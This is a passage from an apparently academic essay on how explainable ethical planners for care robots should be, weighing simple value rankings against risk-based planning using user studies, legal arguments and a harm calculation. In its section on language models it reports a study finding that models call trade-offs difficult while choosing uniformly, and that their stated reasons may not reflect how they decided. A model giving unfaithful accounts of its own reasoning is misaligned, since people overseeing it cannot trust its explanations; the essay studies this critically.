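The two models differ little in fidelity at first, since both can take their reasons from the comparison that produced the choice. They differ more when someone shortens the explanation, and explanations from hypothetical retrospection need shortening more often. Speith faces this problem with his own decision procedure, which builds a graph of arguments as it decides. In one example, a care robot enters a room, finds that the patient needs resuscitation, and leaves to recharge. It leaves because it has too little power to succeed, even though its duty to try to resuscitate ranks above its duty to keep its battery charged. The graph contains this reason,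 but only an expert could read it there, so a further step has to translate it into ordinary language. Speith leaves the technical details of that step to future research.

The translation can differ between listeners. After a successful resuscitation, the robot could give a doctor the patient's cardiac status and the regulation that applied, but tell the patient only that he had a heart attack and that it tried to revive him. Speith accepts that simplifying loses some fidelity but defends it by comparison with physics. Galileo's law of falling bodies is strictly false, but schools teach it because it is simple and gives nearly the right answer close to the ground.

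This defence depends on knowing when the approximation fails. "Hal will die if he waits" would be a reasonable simplification if his chance of dying were 99.9%. In the insulin case his chance is 84%, so the simplification would be wrong about one time in six.

How easily a listener can assess an explanation depends on what they want to check. A nurse can learn from the ordered-values model whether the blood robot puts safety above speed. But Carla needs hypothetical retrospection to learn her own risk if Hal takes her insulin, and neither model gives her a justification for the designer's ranking.

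Even fidelity has no single agreed measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) constructs a case in which three criteria are used to judge three explanations of the same model output. Each explanation scores how much four input features mattered. One criterion compares all four scores with how far the output falls when each feature is missing. The other two consider only the two features with the highest scores. Any two of the criteria rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders.

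A similar disagreement can arise for ethical planners, even though their rules are explicit. A natural test of a stated reason is to remove it, run the program again and see whether the verdict changes. If nobody minded the horn, the blood robot would use it for routine deliveries, so annoyance passes as the reason for asking. Reading the letters fails this test, because the lie alone would still rule that plan out. Whether "because reading the letters is bad" counts as faithful therefore depends on whether a reason must be necessary for the verdict or only sufficient.

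### Whether people can learn a robot's principle

The 2022 study by Krarup and colleagues comes closest to measuring prediction. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Each participant read the lever version of the trolley problem, followed by a robot's verdict on pulling the lever and a one-sentence reason based on one of three principles. About half also read the robot's verdict on doing nothing and the reason for that verdict, which made their explanation contrastive.

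The participants then read the footbridge version. They rated on a five-point scale how likely the robot was to conclude that pushing the man is ethical, that refraining is, that both are, or that neither is.

| Principle | Verdict on the lever, with the reason | Correct prediction for the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permitted: pulling a lever is not bad in itself | Pushing forbidden, refraining permitted |
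| Utilitarianism | Permitted: saving five lives is better than saving one | Pushing permitted, refraining forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden: it causes one person's death | Pushing forbidden, refraining permitted |

The predictions depended strongly on the principle. People who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing than people who had read either of the other reasons did. The contrast with the deontological group is the best evidence that the reasons affected the predictions, because both groups had seen the robot permit pulling the lever, so that verdict alone could not explain why their predictions differed.

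Contrastive explanations had slightly stronger effects than the shorter ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For the do-no-harm principle, the difference closest to significance (p = 0.065) concerned whether the robot would permit refraining, which only the contrastive explanation mentioned. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the missing half of an explanation when it is obvious enough.

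The study has important gaps as a test of how easy the principles are to explain. Deontology and do-no-harm lead to the same verdicts in the footbridge case, so correct predictions would not show that people could tell the two apart. The study also had no group without an explanation, so we cannot calculate how much the explanations helped. The deontological group had to assume that the robot counted pushing as bad in itself, because the explanation did not list the actions it counted as bad. That assumption is safe for pushing a man off a bridge, but less safe for many choices on a hospital ward.

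Each of the three principles can also be stated in one sentence. The results show that people can apply a simple principle to a new case after one example, including the utilitarian principle, which takes the most computation. This does not establish that people would fail with a more complex principle. Krarup and colleagues expect that for principles with several rules, such as double effect, the robot may have to explain the principle as well as the verdict.

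### Short answers and full ones

A complex planner could try to make up for its complexity by answering only the question someone asks. Winikoff tested this with two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. Of 161 respondents, 104 remained after checks for attention and consistency. Each read descriptions of three situations per system and received a full explanation, a contrastive one or none.

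Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, people given contrastive explanations had a median trust of 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. People given full explanations had medians between 3.0 and 3.17. People given no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either other group. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were significantly less confident than people given none that the system had acted correctly.

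Yet people did not consistently prefer the explanations that produced more trust. When everyone later saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations, the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly either. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation disappoints people when it rules out an alternative they had not considered, such as flipping the pancake by tossing it.

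The results suggest that ethical planners should not print every argument, and that a complex model could benefit from shorter answers. But both kinds of explanation described the same agents, so the study cannot show whether people would have trusted a simpler agent more than a complex one with good contrastive answers. Winikoff also describes the systems as trustworthy, which makes extra trust a good result. A hospital would need to know whether the same explanations also raised trust in a robot that was making a mistake.

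Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues found in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025, first released in 2024) that longer explanations got better ratings. In their study, 54 people watched short animations of a car in traffic and explained its behaviour in response to several prompts. For example, they explained why the car chose its actions over others to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and, for a counterfactual prompt, what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. A separate group of 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations.

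Goal-based explanations and those about what influenced the car scored slightly but significantly higher than counterfactual ones. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was equally true when the writers believed a person was driving. Counterfactuals had done better in earlier experiments, but those used much simpler systems. In one by Celar and Byrne, an app judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Gyevnar and colleagues think people treat a more complex system as an agent with purposes and want to hear what those are.

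The less popular explanations described how a different scene would have changed the car's behaviour. They did not compare two plans in the actual scene, so their lower popularity does not count against contrastive explanations. The goal-based prompt was itself contrastive, since it asked why the car took certain actions over others.

The findings on length also conflict less than they appear to. For a car that stopped at a pedestrian crossing, "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06 out of 5, while an explanation that cited traffic laws and the pedestrians' safety scored 4.8. Many of the short explanations probably scored badly because they gave almost no reason, whereas Winikoff's full explanations included facts that did not help answer the question. The number of facts or words is therefore a poor measure of ease of explanation unless what the listener needs is counted separately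 from the rest.

The driving study provides little evidence about fidelity, because people wrote the explanations after watching the car and had no access to any software that controlled it. The raters judged whether the explanations were satisfying and complete, but nobody tested whether the raters could predict the car's next move. An ethical planner might score well on these ratings if its explanations always cited a noble purpose, whether or not that purpose guided its choices.

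### How people explain plans themselves

Designers often assume that a good explanation resembles one a person would give. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues collected explanations from 20 people. The participants saw the best plan for each of four problems: delivering goods, taking pictures with a satellite, building houses and steering a planetary rover. They were then asked to explain why an added requirement, such as using a different truck, made the plan slower or the problem impossible to solve.

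The study includes a measure of how completely a condition explains a difference. Suppose that someone blames a weight limit on a bridge. The researchers remove the limit from both problems, find new plans, and check how much of the difference in cost disappears:

$$\text{Conv} = 1 - \frac{D(\pi_\alpha, \pi^c_\alpha)}{D(\pi, \pi^c)}$$

Here $D$ is the difference in cost between two plans, $\pi$ is the original plan and $\pi^c$ is the plan with the added requirement. The subscript $\alpha$ marks the plans made after removing the condition. If the plans originally take 30 and 45 minutes and both take 30 minutes without the weight limit, the score is 1 − 0/15 = 1, and the limit explains the whole difference. If removing some other condition leaves a gap of 10 minutes, that condition scores 1 − 10/15, or about 0.33.

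The participants produced 160 explanations of 7 to 88 words. Of these, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed. The researchers could identify at least one specific condition in 151 explanations, and found 265 mentions of conditions overall. Of these mentions, 60% explained the whole difference and 18% were irrelevant. For example, several people blamed the time needed to switch on a satellite's second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing something else.

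People who explain plans can therefore be wrong about them, and a program that copied their explanations too closely could give less faithful explanations. The study also only partly supports the idea that one deciding reason is the natural form of an explanation. Of the 151 explanations, 71 cited a single condition and 80 cited two or more. This is reasonably encouraging for the ordered-values model, which often needs to name only one value, but it does not suggest that a planner that gave two or three reasons would seem strange.

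None of the four problems involved moral values. The measure would need changing for a model that ranks plans without giving them a cost. The researchers studied how people write explanations but did not test how well others understand them. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 participants, who each wrote eight explanations.

### Moral and practical reasons for refusing

Sometimes a robot has both a moral and a practical reason to refuse a request. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), asked 97 people which reasons it should give. In their videos, someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee, so the requests vary in how wrong and how difficult they are. Each participant saw three requests and picked the best of four possible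 refusals for each.

This produced 291 choices:

| Reason in the refusal | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral only | 132 | 45% |
| Moral and practical | 126 | 43% |
| Practical only | 13 | 4% |
| None | 20 | 7% |

Neither the severity of the wrong nor the difficulty of the action affected these preferences. Some participants thought the practical reason weakened the moral one. Others wanted to know what the robot could do, or thought people would stop asking if they knew the robot was incapable.

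The near-even split means that the shortest sufficient explanation will not suit everyone. Giving the explanation people prefer can also take extra computation, because many planners discard impossible actions before they check any values. If the robot rejects a throw because its arm is too weak, the faithful explanation is the practical one, which almost nobody preferred. To add an equally faithful moral reason, the program would have to evaluate an action it had already ruled out.

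The participants had already read about the robot's abilities, which may have made the practical reasons seem less useful. They also considered even the mildest requests wrong (those with an empty cup had an average rating of 4.7 out of 7), so their preferences might change for a request that is only slightly rude. Every refusal came from the same imagined robot, so the results concern what to include in an explanation, not which ethical model to use.

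None of these five studies directly compares a simple ethical planner with a complex one. Such a comparison would give both planners the same scenarios, including some where they reach different verdicts. One group of participants would see only the verdicts, and the others would also read explanations from one planner or the other. Everyone would then predict verdicts in new scenarios, to measure comprehensibility, and look for planted faults, such as a wrong ranking or a badly estimated risk, to measure assessability. The complex planner's explanations should include contrastive ones, because comparing its full record with a single sentence from the simple planner would largely test the effect of length.

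### Reasons from language models

Measured by how much work the machine must do, language models are among the easiest systems to get moral reasons from. A model can add a paragraph of reasons to almost any verdict in seconds, without running a planner again or listing candidate reasons. But the paragraph may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Speith illustrates the general problem with Immanuel Kant's honest merchant, whose customers can't tell from his behaviour whether he is honest out of duty or out of fear for his reputation.

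The reasons given for a verdict can be good without being the ones that produced it. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), 590 people compared answers to twelve standard moral scenarios. The answers came from six language models released in 2024 and early 2025 and from people without training in philosophy. GPT-4o did significantly better than the human answers at linking moral reasons to the relevant features of a scenario, while the other five models did about as well as the human answers. GPT-4o's advantage was small, since the estimate implies that raters would prefer its reasons about 54% of the time. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers had selected the best of four to six for each scenario.

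The raters judged whether the reasons were good, not whether they were faithful. Each answer also gave the relevant features numerical weights that added up to 100. In principle, one could change a feature with a high weight and see whether the verdict changed, but the raters judged only whether the weights seemed sensible.

*Crocodile Tears*, by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, compared what language models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families report about their decisions with what they choose. According to the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*, the models described tragic trade-offs, where both options have a serious moral downside, as difficult. But in nearly 87% of these trials, all four chose the same option, the one associated with worker safety rather than alternatives such as environmental protection or vocational training. In earlier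 research, people who were truly undecided chose between the options roughly at random.

The researchers interpret this as a hidden ranking of values behind feigned moral conflict. The uniform choices are good evidence of a stable preference but weaker evidence that the reported difficulty was false, since a judge can find a case painful and still decide it the same way every time. The result does show that a language model's report of difficulty is a poor guide to how firmly it will choose.

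An ordered-values planner with worker safety at the top would be just as uniform, and anyone could read the ranking that produced its choices. With a language model, an experimenter has to infer the ranking from the choices. The experimenter could test a stated reason by changing the fact cited in it. If the model's stated reason for protecting the workers is that their lives were at risk, the experimenter could reduce the danger to a bruise. If the model still chose worker safety and gave another equally fluent reason, people would have grounds to doubt the original one.

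## Whether the simpler model should be preferred

Unlike a language model, the ordered-values model and hypothetical retrospection can both output the reasons that determined a choice. Supporters of the ordered-values model, the simpler of the two, have to show that its shorter reasons make up for its worse verdicts in some scenarios.

### Reasons owed to the people affected

One argument for the simpler model has three premises:

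1. People who make decisions that seriously affect others owe them reasons.
2. A hospital keeps this duty when it lets a robot decide.
3. The hospital can meet the duty better with a simpler model.

Baum and colleagues support the first premise with the example of software that advises politicians and judges. They argue that in a liberal democracy, people must be able to scrutinise such software and have its outputs justified on request. Dennis and Fisher, who made the comparison with a satnav, add that anything a community treats as a moral value is critically important to that community.

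In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, nobody has a right to one. According to a summary by MINT Research, they accept that explanations can be important but consider a general right to them often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

The law is also divided on whether automated decisions must be explained, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but it mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, outside its main provisions. The United States has no general right to an explanation. Lenders there must give specific reasons when they turn someone down for credit, and in 2022 and 2023 the federal regulator told them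 that a model's complexity did not excuse them from doing so. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, although the duty to give reasons remains. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

A narrower version of the first premise is easier to defend. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) treats an explanation as a prerequisite for contesting an automated decision, since people need to know the grounds for a decision to challenge it. On this view, the explanation has to cover the reasons, the logic and the "normative basis". The ordered-values model does well on the first two, but its normative basis is the ranking, and the program contains no justification for that.

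One might object to the second premise on the grounds that a robot can't owe anybody anything. Baum and colleagues agree that current systems are not full moral agents. The duty then falls on the hospital, which can meet it in several ways. Dennis and Fisher mention documents that set out the rules, explanations extracted after a decision, and an "ethical black box" from which investigators can reconstruct what happened. An inquiry into a death can spend weeks on a record with fourteen attacks, though a visitor startled by a horn may need only a one-sentence explanation.

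The third premise is the hardest to defend, because Baum and colleagues' own planner is complex. It builds an argument for each principle that applies in each situation the robot might be in. It weights each argument by the probability of the situation and the importance of the principle, and adds up the weights in favour of each action. It then adds the action's expected utility and picks the action with the highest total. For example, an action with moral support of 18 and expected utility of 3 totals 21, so it beats one with 10 of each, which totals 20.

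Baum and colleagues concede that this design cannot guarantee that a care robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the slightest hope, because a probable minor need can outweigh an improbable emergency. They still consider the robot's behaviour justifiable, because it always acts on the strongest combination of reasons and can report them. They chose a planner that decides by weighing reasons because of the duty to give reasons, and such a planner can be complicated.

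Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, sets a similar standard. An explanation should give real insight into why the agent acted, which excludes both plausible stories made up afterwards and opaque policies learned from large training sets. Langley's example is a driver who runs red lights and drives on a sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver explains that saving a life had priority over traffic laws.

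The ordered-values model could give that explanation almost word for word. But if a pedestrian on the sidewalk asked how much danger she had been in, the driver would need to talk about risk, as hypothetical retrospection does. Both models meet Langley's standard, and neither is opaque in the stronger sense that *explanation and the right to explanation* describes, where even a system's designers cannot follow how it decides. The duty to give reasons is therefore a good argument against opaque systems, but a much weaker one for preferring the ordered-values model to hypothetical retrospection.

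### Finding and correcting errors

Dennis and Fisher also want people to understand how a machine reasons so that they can predict its behaviour and diagnose its errors. They offer no measurements, but the argument is plausible. Staff who understand a planner's reasons can notice bad ones, and the designer can then correct the rule responsible. Both steps are easier if the rule is short. If the blood robot sounds its horn beside an operating theatre "because asking would delay the blood", a nurse can tell that speed ranks too high, and the designer only has to move one level to fix this.

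The first step fails if the explanation leaves out what went wrong. The legal scholar Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, recounts the case of Tammy Dobbs. An algorithm wrongly cut her medical assistance in half because it ignored one of her health conditions, and only a lawsuit revealed the error. Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her file, and she got a correction only when one conscientious person checked. In both cases the program had the wrong facts, which can happen to a simple model as easily as to a complex one.

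A supporter of simple models could answer that omissions are easier to notice in a short explanation. Dobbs might have noticed that one of her conditions was missing from a list of five, but probably not from a score built from hundreds of factors. This helps only listeners who already know the missing fact. If Hal takes Carla's insulin, she can't notice that the explanation omits her 25% risk of dying unless someone has told her about that risk.

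The second step, correcting the rule, has limits too. Moving courtesy above speed would change every other delivery that depends on those two levels, and no reordering can make the ordered-values model account for probabilities. In hypothetical retrospection, a designer can correct a wrong probability, but it is harder to foresee which choices will change.

The third claim, that short rules make errors easier to diagnose, is also only partly true. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system that learns from professional ethicists how to weigh ethical features against each other. Its principle is a set of inequalities in several dimensions, which few people could take in as a whole. But GenEth explains each choice by showing how two options compared on each feature, so an ethicist could see that it had accepted too much danger to a patient for a small gain in privacy.

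Model checking, in which a program examines every state that a system can reach, can catch programming errors that nobody would notice in an explanation. The designers of ETHAN, the planner for aircraft emergencies, used it to verify that ETHAN would violate an ethical principle only if all its other options were worse. However, model checking does not test whether the ranking of principles is right. People still have to judge that, and a short ranking makes it easier.

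### Acceptance and deserved trust

Grandi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that an easily understood model would help the public accept ethical robots. This is a reason to prefer such a model only if acceptance does some good and the robot deserves it.

A simpler planner can do more good than a better-performing one if staff follow its advice more often. Suppose a complex planner would prevent 100 injuries a year if staff always followed its advice, and a simple one would prevent 80. If staff follow the complex planner 60% of the time and the simple one 90% of the time, the complex planner prevents 60 injuries and the simple one 72. Similarly, Baum and colleagues argue that even if a system behaves as well as any could, people may reject it where it would help them if they can't understand its reasons and have no good grounds to trust it.

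Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, also base their case on trust. They argue that treating informed consent as a single, completed transaction is too rigid, especially when businesses find further uses for people's data. The same reasoning could apply to care robots. A patient who accepts one on admission cannot foresee all the choices it will make, and later explanations would help her decide whether to keep accepting it.

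People can have good grounds to trust things they don't understand. Most airline passengers could not explain how an autopilot works, but they reasonably rely on its safety record. Supporters of simple models can reply that moral choices often have no equivalent record. Investigators can count crashes, but people disagree about whether a robot was wrong to put one patient's privacy ahead of delivering sixty lunches on time. When people can't agree on what counts as a failure, they have to judge the reasons for the choice. This reply is weaker for injuries and deaths, which a hospital can count.

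People can also understand an explanation and still trust the system more than it deserves. In Winikoff's experiment, participants trusted the same agents more when given contrastive explanations than when given full ones. If a hospital chose a planner because its explanations were reassuring, staff could stop checking it.

### Risks that explanations can reduce

Speith's 2024 paper argues that explainability can offset some known risks of machine ethics. It lists nine specific risks and applies explainability to the four where it considers the benefit greatest:

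| Risk | How Speith expects explanations to help |
|---|---|
| Explicit moral rules make a system easier to corrupt | Developers can trace the source of an error or of tampering |
| The system performs badly, including on moral questions | Developers can find which part of its moral reasoning to adjust |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for what it does | Investigators can attribute responsibility more accurately |
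| People lose control or stop making moral decisions themselves | People can regain control of the situation |
| Machines are not moral agents | Not applied |
| Machines cannot reach the moral standard people would demand | Not applied |
| No computer can run an adequate moral theory | Not applied |
| Machines with moral capacities acquire rights | Not applied |
| One culture's values override another's | Not applied |

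Speith answers the objections about inadequate machines by setting a more modest aim. If companies will deploy the machines anyway, it is worthwhile to make the machines behave even slightly better from a human point of view, whether or not the machines are moral agents. Speith also argues that many of the harmful consequences arise only if designers try to make machines moral in the full human sense.

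The argument favours the simpler model only if shorter explanations reduce the four risks more than longer ones do. They probably do so for responsibility. If the blood robot puts speed before courtesy, an investigator can ask who set its degree of morality to 2. A choice made by hypothetical retrospection may depend on probabilities from several sources, so more people could share the blame.

Simplicity makes a model easier to corrupt, but it also makes the corruption easier to detect. Anyone who can read the ordered-values model's ranking also knows which number to change. Setting the degree of morality to 1 would make the robot sound its horn beside an operating theatre. Its explanation would reveal the change, but only after the horn had sounded. Explanations also help people regain control only if there is time to act on them, and even a one-sentence explanation is too slow when a robot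 is about to hit someone.

The remaining risks also apply to the simpler model. Finding its best plan is PSPACE-complete, so it too has computational limits. A readable ranking can show patients from another culture that the robot puts privacy above family involvement, but it doesn't make the ranking match their values. Speith suggests argument-based decision-making as one way to combine machine ethics with explainability, since people also reach decisions by weighing arguments. This approach is closer to hypothetical retrospection than to a fixed ranking.

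### When a clear reason accompanies a wrong act

The case for the better-performing model is that an ethical planner's first task is to avoid wronging people. An explanation does not undo a wrong, so a planner that wrongs fewer people is better even if its reasons are harder to follow. For example, if the ordered-values model lets a patient die because it cannot represent a 16% chance of survival, she is not helped by the model's ability to explain its decision in one sentence.

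Cox describes a general form of this reasoning, the "Better Decision Argument". The legal scholars Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese have advanced it in the debate over whether people have a right to a human decision, arguing that people's interests in fairness and dignity support only a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. A supporter of hypothetical retrospection could make the same argument about simple and complex planners.

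Many people would say that avoiding wrongs is not a planner's only important task. Being treated as someone who deserves an explanation may matter to a patient in itself. But few patients would accept a much higher risk of death for a shorter explanation, so this objection is strongest when the two planners perform almost equally well.

The claim that an explanation can't undo a wrong is also too strong. An agency can correct an error like the one in Dobbs's case by restoring the benefit. If she had known earlier which conditions the algorithm considered, she might not have needed a lawsuit. An explanation that comes too late for one person can also protect the next. But explanations only help in these ways if someone acts on them, and they can't help a patient who has already died.

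The conclusion also assumes that people know which decisions are better, an assumption Cox criticizes in the Better Decision Argument. A hospital can compare how many patients die under each planner, but to judge which planner wrongs fewer people, it also needs a view about theft, privacy and abandonment.

### Moral complexity

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, argues that morality itself is complex. Different moral theories can each give genuine reasons in the same case, so disagreement between them does not just reflect ignorance about which one is correct. If so, a good decision often has to combine several kinds of reason. Yaacov objects that many planners with several theories "collapse into monism", because they use a ranking or another rule to pick one theory for each decision. Such a planner could clearly explain the one consideration it used but omit the others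 that mattered.

Yaacov's example is Mr Johnson, a care home resident with severe cognitive impairment who physically resists essential treatment and endangers himself and others. Concern for consequences favours sedating him at once. Respect for his autonomy counts against sedation, although his safety still requires someone to intervene. Virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, favours empathy over harsh restraint. Yaacov prefers a combination of minimal sedation, gentle guidance without force, and reassurance.

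Many philosophers would dispute the starting point because they believe one moral theory is correct, even if nobody is sure which. Yaacov replies that considering several theories is still the best practical approach when time and information are short.

The example is less damaging to the ordered-values model than it seems, because the ranking matters only when no available plan satisfies every value. Suppose the model's values are that nobody is injured, that staff use no heavy sedation or forceful restraint, and that Mr Johnson is reassured. Yaacov's combined response satisfies all three, so the model would choose it over any plan that gives one up, as long as its list of actions includes light sedation and reassurance.

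Yaacov's other main example, choosing a site for an airport, is harder to handle with a ranking. The choice affects public health, local ecosystems, jobs, transport and future generations. These effects are all matters of degree, and settling one question changes the others. Moving a runway to spare a wetland might expose a town to noise, and compensating the town might use up the money for a rail link. An ordered-values model that ranked the wetland first could produce the explanation "this site protects the wetland", which would be true and easy to understand, but residents might reasonably feel that it covered only a small part of the decision.

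This counts against simple rankings in such cases, but it does not show that hypothetical retrospection does better. That planner ignores the strength of each theory's objections, so it also loses much of what Yaacov wants to preserve. Yaacov instead proposes a system of language models that would map the moral considerations, exclude unacceptable arguments and weigh the rest in natural language. Yaacov describes this system only conceptually and does not test it.

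The blueprint also has a problem with fidelity. Because full deliberation is slow, Yaacov proposes training a faster model to imitate its results. The faster model could not justify its own choices, so the slower one would reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Langley would not accept such a reconstruction unless it gave real insight into the choice. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the same danger in deriving arguments for a black-box system from the outside.

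### Cox on decisions under moral uncertainty

Cox's main argument is that conscientious judges often can't give the reasons that actually produced their decisions. Critics of automated judging often demand this of machines and assume that a good human judge can do it. In arguing this, Cox assumes that some rulings are better than others, that a judge aims to give the ruling she ought to give, and that she pursues this aim rationally.

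In Cox's invented case, a self-driving car is heading out of control towards a crowded intersection. A cybersecurity researcher called Turner hacks it and turns it aside, knowing that it will hit a cyclist called Primo. Primo sues. The judge is evenly divided between two legal theories:

- The first says that Primo must win, because saving others is no defence for someone who uses a person as a mere means.
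- The second says that Turner must win, because public necessity is a complete defence.

Under each theory, the opposite ruling would also be obviously wrong. As far as the judge can tell, the options are perfectly balanced, so flipping a coin is rational. Suppose Turner wins the toss. If the judge writes that public necessity is a complete defence, the ruling is right under the second theory. If he adds that he chose this theory by flipping a coin, the ruling fails under both theories, because under both the answer is obvious. Disclosing his real reasons would guarantee the failure he was trying to avoid, so he leaves them out.

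Cox extends the point to judges who lean towards one theory and to more sophisticated methods than a coin. Cox claims that when a judge is uncertain what she ought to do and responds rationally, her stated reasons will *often* differ from her operative ones. Cox concludes only that critics cannot prefer human judges on the ground that they provide explanations of this kind. Cox does not say that the difference is bad, or assess whether machines can explain themselves.

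The argument depends on a judge's written reasons being part of her ruling, so that changing them changes what she has done. For most robots, such as a care robot fetching insulin, the explanation is normally separate from the act. Telling an inquiry that two moral theories conflicted, and that the planner ranked them equally, does not make fetching the insulin any worse under either theory. The planner can therefore report its real reasons without defeating its aim.

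With equal ranks, hypothetical retrospection tells Hal to wait because waiting is less likely to be open to criticism. Both a utilitarian and someone who believes that stealing is simply wrong would think that a poor reason. A hospital might face a similar temptation to announce only that stealing is wrong, since at least one side would accept that. But unlike Cox's judge, the hospital could give the full record to anyone who asked without changing what the robot had done.

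The ordered-values model avoids this awkward explanation because someone has settled the uncertainty in advance. Suppose a hospital committee is evenly split on whether urgent deliveries should come before courtesy, and flips a coin. The robot will later explain that both plans were safe but asking would have delayed the blood. That explanation accurately describes how the program chose, but it leaves out the coin toss that decided the ranking.

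Cox also gives two reasons not to program a machine to follow only the most plausible theory. First, suppose that theory permits a ruling for either side, while a slightly less plausible one requires a ruling for the plaintiff. Both theories permit ruling for the plaintiff, but a machine that follows only the first might rule for the defendant. Second, theories can disagree about the stakes. Suppose a judge has 90% confidence in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake, and 10% in one on which ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake. If, for illustration, the mistakes have severities of 1 and 100, the expected severity is 0.9 for ruling for the plaintiff and 10 for ruling for the defendant. Cox warns that this calculation often can't be done, because the theories may not share a scale.

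Both planners can handle the first case. In the ordered-values model, a designer can place the less plausible theory's verdict on a lower level, where it breaks the tie. In hypothetical retrospection, the less plausible theory attacks the ruling for the defendant, and the other theory has no preference that would block the attack.

Neither planner handles a case in which the more plausible theory favours an option that would be a huge mistake under the less plausible one. If the more plausible theory ranks higher, both planners choose that option. If hypothetical retrospection ranks the theories equally, each option receives one attack and they tie, however large the difference in stakes. The more complex model gains nothing here because it does not measure how confident people are in each theory or how much each mistake would matter.

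Cox suggests asking how many cases to decide at once. A self-driving car has no time to deliberate before a collision, so its designers have to settle many cases in advance. Human drivers rely on rules of thumb for the same reason. Courts, by contrast, exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time. By this reasoning, a fixed ranking suits the blood robot's encounters in corridors better than it suits a decision about Hal's insulin.

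### A comparison with numbers

The arguments about errors and harm pull in opposite directions, and which one wins depends on quantities that a hospital could in principle measure. A simple formula for the harm from uncaught errors is

$$H = N \times e \times (1 - r) \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions, $e$ is the share that are wrong, $r$ is the share of wrong decisions that staff catch in time because they understand the reasons, and $c$ is the average cost of an error they miss. All the figures that follow are illustrative. None of the user studies described earlier measured $r$.

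Suppose each model makes 10,000 decisions a year, and a nurse reads the explanation before the robot acts. A decision counts as an error if the hospital's ethics panel would reject it after a full review. The simple model makes 400 errors. Of these, 300 come from a bad ranking, and the nurse catches 80% of them. The other 100 come from risks that the model cannot represent, and she catches none of them because the explanations omit those risks. She therefore catches 240 of the 400 errors, or 60%. The complex model makes 200 errors, but she catches 10% of them because its explanations are hard to follow.

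If every missed error costs 1 unit, the simple model causes 400 × 0.4 = 160 units of harm and the complex one 200 × 0.9 = 180. The simple model wins despite making twice as many errors. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Situation | Simple model | Complex model | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse checks every decision | 160 | 180 | Simple |
| Same, on a ward where the unrepresented risks do not arise | 60 | 180 | Simple |
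| Same as the first row, but each missed risk costs 5 units | 560 | 180 | Complex |
| Robot acts before anyone can check | 400 | 200 | Complex |
| Better explanations let the nurse catch 30% of the complex model's errors | 160 | 140 | Complex |

The simple model's lead in the first row is fragile. It disappears if the nurse catches more than 20% of the complex model's errors or fewer than 55% of the simple model's. It also disappears if each missed risk counts for more than 1.2 units, which seems likely when the risks include injury or death. In the second row the lead is much larger, and the complex model would do better only if the nurse caught more than 70% of its errors.

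Understanding can also lead people to reject good decisions. A nurse who understands the simple model's reasons may stop the robot because she disagrees with a ranking that the ethics panel would uphold. If she wrongly stops 1% of the simple model's 9,600 correct decisions a year, and each wrongful stop does 1 unit of harm, the model's total harm rises from 160 to 256 units. If she wrongly stops only 0.2% of the complex model's 9,800 correct decisions, because she rarely understands them well enough to object, its total harm rises from 180 to about 200 units, which is now less than the simple model's.

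The formula also leaves out learning. Suppose the hospital corrects the cause of every error that the nurse catches, so that it never recurs, and all the other errors recur each year. The harm from missed errors in year $n$ is then

$$H_{\text{simple}} = 100 + 60 \times 0.2^{\,n-1} \qquad H_{\text{complex}} = 200 \times 0.9^{\,n}$$

The simple model's harm falls quickly, from 160 in the first year to 112 in the second and about 102 in the third. It then stays just above 100, because correcting the ranking cannot remove the errors caused by missing probabilities. The complex model's harm falls more slowly, from 180 to 162 to 146, but it keeps falling and reaches 96 in the seventh year, below the simple model's. This assumes that the cause of every error in the complex model can be corrected. Some might not be correctable, such as the cause of its failure to distinguish one death from a thousand,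 and then its harm would level off too.

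## Whether the choice is forced

The hospital in that calculation had to choose between a planner that made fewer errors and one whose errors a nurse could catch. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers of machine learning models usually don't face such a choice. People can follow an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, directly. A black box is either too complicated to follow or a trade secret, so people have to rely on a second model that approximates it. Rudin calls it a myth that the black box must be more accurate.

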